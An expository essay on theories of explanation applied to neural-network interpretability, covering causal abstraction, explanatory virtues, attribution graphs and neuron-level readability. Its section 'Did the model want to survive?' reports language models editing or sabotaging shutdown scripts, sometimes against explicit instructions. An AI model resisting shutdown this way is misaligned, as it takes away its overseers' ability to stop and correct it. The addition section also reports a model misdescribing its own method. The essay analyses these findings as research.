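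Other choices that seemed arbitrary in earlier examples also determine which question an explanation answers. Changing the baseline reversed the sign of the applicant's income score, and both signs are correct because each baseline corresponds to a different question. In activation patching, the corrupted sentence sets the comparison. A head that detects that a name should come next can't explain why the model answered "Mary" rather than "John", but it would help explain why the model answered with a name rather than a verb.

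Contrasts narrow down the relevant causes, but a network may still differ in thousands of ways between two runs.

### Knowing the parts

Woodward's standard allows an explanation to leave out how a system works inside, but philosophers known as mechanists want that included. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities whose organisation produces a regular result. To explain the result, a person has to know what the parts are, what they do and how they fit together.

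Carl Craver proposed a test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change the behaviour of the whole, and changing what the whole is doing should change the part. In a neural network, patching and ablation test the first condition, and changing the input while recording the activations tests the second.

Makelov and colleagues' small network, which copies its input x to its output, shows what each half of Craver's test contributes. The first unit's activation is x, but the unit has no connection to the output, so it passes only the second half. The dormant unit could affect the output but never responds to the input, so it passes only the first half. The third unit correctly passes both. But the sum of the first two units also passes both, because it equals x and copying its value from another run changes the output. Craver's test therefore works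 here if the parts are single units, but fails if any combination of activations can be a part. Mechanists need some other way to decide what the parts of a network are.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a related standard. It calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, one could explain a network that returns the larger of two numbers by saying that it takes the second number and adds any amount by which the first exceeds it. This explanation is behaviourally faithful to two networks described earlier, since both return the larger number for every input. It is explanatorily faithful to only one of them, because the other starts from the first number.

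Someone who only uses the outputs does not need to know about this difference, but an engineer who plans to remove a hidden unit does, because removing the same unit can affect the two networks differently.

### When a simpler algorithm is enough

Geiger and colleagues take a middle position. An explanation should describe steps inside the network, but it may group many units into one step and ignore the rest of the detail. The requirement is causal abstraction, which they write as

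τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the simpler algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

They illustrate this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike in one respect, namely that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Chimpanzees can do it, and so can two-year-old children, if they get some help from symbols. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

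1. Check whether the first two objects match.
2. Check whether the other two match.
3. Answer "yes" if both checks had the same result.

Here is a simplified version of their example network, with each object coded as 0 or 1:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- output = the distance between h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, where 0 means "yes"

Units h1 and h2 together correspond to the first check. Unit h1 detects a difference in the first pair only when x1 is larger, and h2 only when x2 is larger, so the result is "match" when both units are 0. No single unit detects the difference in both cases.

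For the input 0, 1, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the network outputs 1, meaning "no". We then copy h3 and h4 from a run on 0, 1, 1, 0, where the second pair differs. The algorithm predicts that the answer becomes "yes", because both checks now find a difference. In the network, h1 + h2 and h3 + h4 are both 1, so the output is 0 and the prediction is right.

A trained network is rarely this tidy. When Geiger and colleagues trained one on this task, they could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of units. The algorithm fit only after they rotated the space of activations so that each new axis was a mixture of several units.

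Sutter and colleagues' argument implies that if researchers may use any translation between network and algorithm, every sufficiently large network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept this as a statement about what "implement" means, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network.

Geiger and colleagues think an account is explanatory when it predicts behavior on new inputs, since we rarely care only about the ones we have already tested. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and we believe the child uses the three-step algorithm. We can then predict that the child will also succeed with arrows pointing up or down, if the child can tell them apart. A lookup table that matches the algorithm to the original test items makes no prediction about arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that this works for language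 models too. Researchers who had located a model's causal variables with simple linear translations could better predict whether it would handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices that switches to an unfamiliar currency.

Geiger and colleagues' account can also explain mistakes. If the units for the second check signal "match" when the objects differ, we can say that the network gave the wrong answer because it misrepresented the pair. This requires accepting an algorithm that doesn't fit the network perfectly. A more complicated algorithm, with an exception for that one input, would fit perfectly but leave no mistake to explain. They think the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, particularly if it predicts more.

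### Choosing between explanations that fit

Scientists choose between theories using qualities such as simplicity and successful prediction. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect such qualities from several philosophical traditions and define them mathematically for research on neural networks. They were responding to a dispute in which two groups studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and published plausible explanations that described incompatible mechanisms.

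In this framework, an explanation's accuracy is the probability it assigns to the data it was built to fit, and its fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data collected later. A list of the lender's past decisions is perfectly accurate but not at all fruitful, while the rule about 2.7 times the monthly income is both accurate and fruitful.

Breadth means that an explanation connects observations instead of accounting for them one by one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure this as

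log [P(all the data) / (P(first item) × P(second item) × …)]

where each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose an explanation implies that a network will treat two applicants alike, but leaves it open whether both get a loan or neither does. Each refusal has a probability of 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the probability that the network refuses both is 0.5. The ratio is 2. An explanation that treated the two decisions as unrelated would have a ratio of 1.

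They also want explanations that are hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If a person can rescue an explanation from any awkward result by adding an exception, its success means little. The measure is

log(accuracy) − complexity

and an explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers this score. Take an explanation that is 10 bits long and gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 decisions. Using logarithms to base 2, it scores −15.2 − 10 = −25.2. An exception that costs 12 more bits and raises the probability to 0.95 gives −7.4 − 22 = −29.4, so it isn't worth adding. With 1,000 decisions, the scores would be −162 and −96, and the exception would have earned its place.

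Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that these qualities are signs of truth as well as conveniences. That is plausible in physics, where simple laws have often succeeded. It is less certain for a neural network, which may rely on many memorised answers and rules of thumb, and in that case a simple account of it would be wrong. In their companion paper, they make the assumption explicit by conjecturing that when networks generalise to new cases, humans can understand the algorithms they have learned. They argue that research into mechanisms would be hopeless if this were false.

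### Who is asking?

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that the aim of explaining a model is to help someone understand it, so judging an explanation requires knowing who that person is and what they need. A simplified model that is false in detail can still give a user real understanding, just as an underground railway map helps passengers even though it distorts distances. The court in Dun & Bradstreet similarly favoured an intelligible account over a complete formula.

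A user who feels that they understand may be mistaken, like the participants in Baer and colleagues' study who described the wrong pattern. A pragmatist therefore also needs a test of success that doesn't depend on how the user feels, such as whether the user can now predict or correct the model.

Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people want explanations of models as a means to other ends, such as checking that the outputs are trustworthy or that the model doesn't discriminate. They can often check these things directly. An investigator can find out whether a lender's network treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions about similar applicants from each group, without knowing how the hidden units work. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

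A good test record is weak evidence of how a model will behave in conditions that nobody tested. Adebayo and colleagues' bird-and-dog network, which had learned to rely on backgrounds, would have looked reliable on more pictures like those in its training set. As Krishnan could point out, testing it on birds in front of other backgrounds could have revealed the problem without anyone looking inside the network. But someone has to think of varying the backgrounds first, and an explanation can suggest that.

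Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model to an oracle when it has a good record but we have no explanation for its answers. Its past accuracy may give us reason to believe those answers, but that reason has nothing to do with the subject of the question. This may be enough for a weather forecast, but it is less reassuring for a system that might behave differently once its tasks change.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

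Some of the most detailed explanations of a large model's behaviour come from the company Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues drew "attribution graphs" for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Train an additional network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features, which are easier to interpret than the original activations.
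2. Run both on a prompt. Keep the model's attention weights fixed, and add corrections wherever the imitation is inexact.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. Remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
5. Test the resulting account by suppressing or amplifying features in the original model.

The third step uses backpropagation. Because the attention weights are fixed, each feature contributes linearly to the next feature's input, so multiplying its activation by the slope gives its exact contribution. The explanation therefore uses gradients, but only after researchers have chosen the parts to analyze, and they check the result with interventions.

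For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed two paths. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other combined the final digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate was enough to pick out 95.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. They found no sign of this method in the graph. They suggest that during training the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately.

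The model's account is a good argument that 95 is the right answer. As an explanation of how the model got there, it fails Woodward's standard because it makes the wrong predictions about what would happen if something changed. It implies that an error in the final digits could also make the tens digit wrong through the carried 1, whereas the graph implies that interfering with the final-digit path would leave an answer of roughly the right size.

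The graph also has some of the breadth that Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for. The features that combine 6 and 9 were also active outside arithmetic problems, for example when the model had to work out a journal's year from its volume number.

Still, the researchers report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which for some behaviours is the main thing a person would want to know.

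### Did the model want to survive?

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models had edited a script that would have shut them down. The models were solving mathematics problems on a computer when they learned that it would soon switch off, and some changed the script so that they could continue. Many readers thought this looked like an instinct for self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting suggested that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its tasks, a more mundane explanation than self-preservation. The instructions did not make clear whether finishing the tasks or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers reworded them to state that allowing the shutdown came first, even if the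 tasks remained unfinished, Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3.

The experiment separated two explanations with one change to the input, without any access to weights or activations. A clearer instruction about priorities should have made little difference if the model interfered because it wanted to keep running, but it should have stopped the interference if the model had misread what the user wanted.

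This is a good explanation by Woodward's standard, because the researchers found something that made the difference and could use it to control the outcome. A mechanist would object that they hadn't identified any part of the network that weighs instructions against each other. That missing detail might not matter to a developer deciding whether to rewrite a prompt or to worry about the model's motives.

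Despite this result, some models may still have a weak tendency to preserve themselves, which gives way to a clear order but affects behaviour when the orders are vague. Palisade later reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models, including Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. How often they did so depended on the wording, including whether the prompt mentioned the model's own survival. An explanation that works for one model and one set of instructions may need retesting for others.

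### Are the parts already readable?

The attribution graphs depended on a second network because many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons, the hidden units in a model's MLP layers. A neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

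Nick Cammarata helped establish that view, but he rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the company Goodfire, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that poor design made the later layers of InceptionV1 messy. He finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret when the network keeps the same size and training data but uses design improvements that engineers have since adopted for other reasons.

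Language models also look more interpretable than expected. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the other 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. He argues that much of what looks like confusion is a neuron's original job expanding. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

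In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Goodfire published in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model to zero, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

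Other groups have reached compatible results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the features of sparse autoencoders, and used gradients to trace circuits through them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

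Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. In the words of IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he thinks the claim "stretches 'readable' too far".

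Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Both hidden units of the loan network have a clear meaning, but the rule about 2.7 times the monthly income depends on how the units combine, so knowing what each unit means is not enough to find it. A mechanist would say that reading the neurons identifies the parts but not how they are organised.

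The number of parts also remains large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 models and measured how many neurons each one needs for a single token if its loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high in the largest because it has so many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a full account of one token would be far too long to read, and someone would still have to decide which of them are relevant to the question.

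### Building the explanation in

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people should avoid the problem where they can by using interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere. If it always agreed with the model, we could use the explanation instead.

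Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules predicted arrests about as accurately. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. A defendant can check every rule and object to one, for instance because it uses their sex.

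Rules like these work for tables with a few meaningful columns, but nobody has a short list of rules that can write an essay. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore try to build some interpretability into a language model during training. Their co-author Julius Adebayo earlier led the tests that checked saliency maps by scrambling networks' weights.

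Their paper defines a faithful attribution by two conditions, relative to a chosen set of interventions. One is agreement: the attribution must predict the effect of each intervention to within a stated tolerance,

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The other condition is validity, which means that training must have prepared the model for the states that the interventions create. A black square pasted over a photograph fails this condition if the training images included no such squares.

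Under this definition, whether a gradient is faithful depends on which interventions are specified. For the siren with both detectors on, the plain gradient meets the agreement condition for tiny changes to the inputs. It fails the condition for switching both detectors off, which people are more likely to ask about.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training ensures that a given kind of attribution meets five conditions. The attribution must satisfy agreement and validity, the attributed variables must take part in computing the output, and their descriptions must be accurate. Together, the variables must also account for a large enough share of the prediction, with the rest reported.

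Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights, was trained to meet these conditions. Just before the output, it expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts, chosen from a library of more than 33,000, and a remainder, so each logit is also a sum. In an invented example, the logit for "goal" might be 3.0, with 2.1 from a concept for football, 0.6 from a concept for ambition and 0.3 from the remainder. Removing the football concept would lower the logit by exactly 2.1. The model was also trained to fill in randomly hidden words, so a hidden word is a normal input for it and makes a natural baseline.

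Adding concepts reduced performance less than many researchers would have expected. Steerling-8B's average score on standard tests was within about 10% of those of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, this loss did not grow with model size, and larger models' concepts were easier to interpret.

The guarantee covers only part of the computation from input to output. The sum shows exactly how much the football concept raised the logit for "goal". But an ordinary transformer still computes whether that concept is present, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that a person can follow every neuron or attention head in it. Explaining why the model detected football in the text requires the other methods, starting with hiding words to see which ones affect the result.

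A concept can also contain information that isn't in its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of removing it, so every intervention would confirm the explanation. But a person who read the label would still misunderstand why the model gave its answer.
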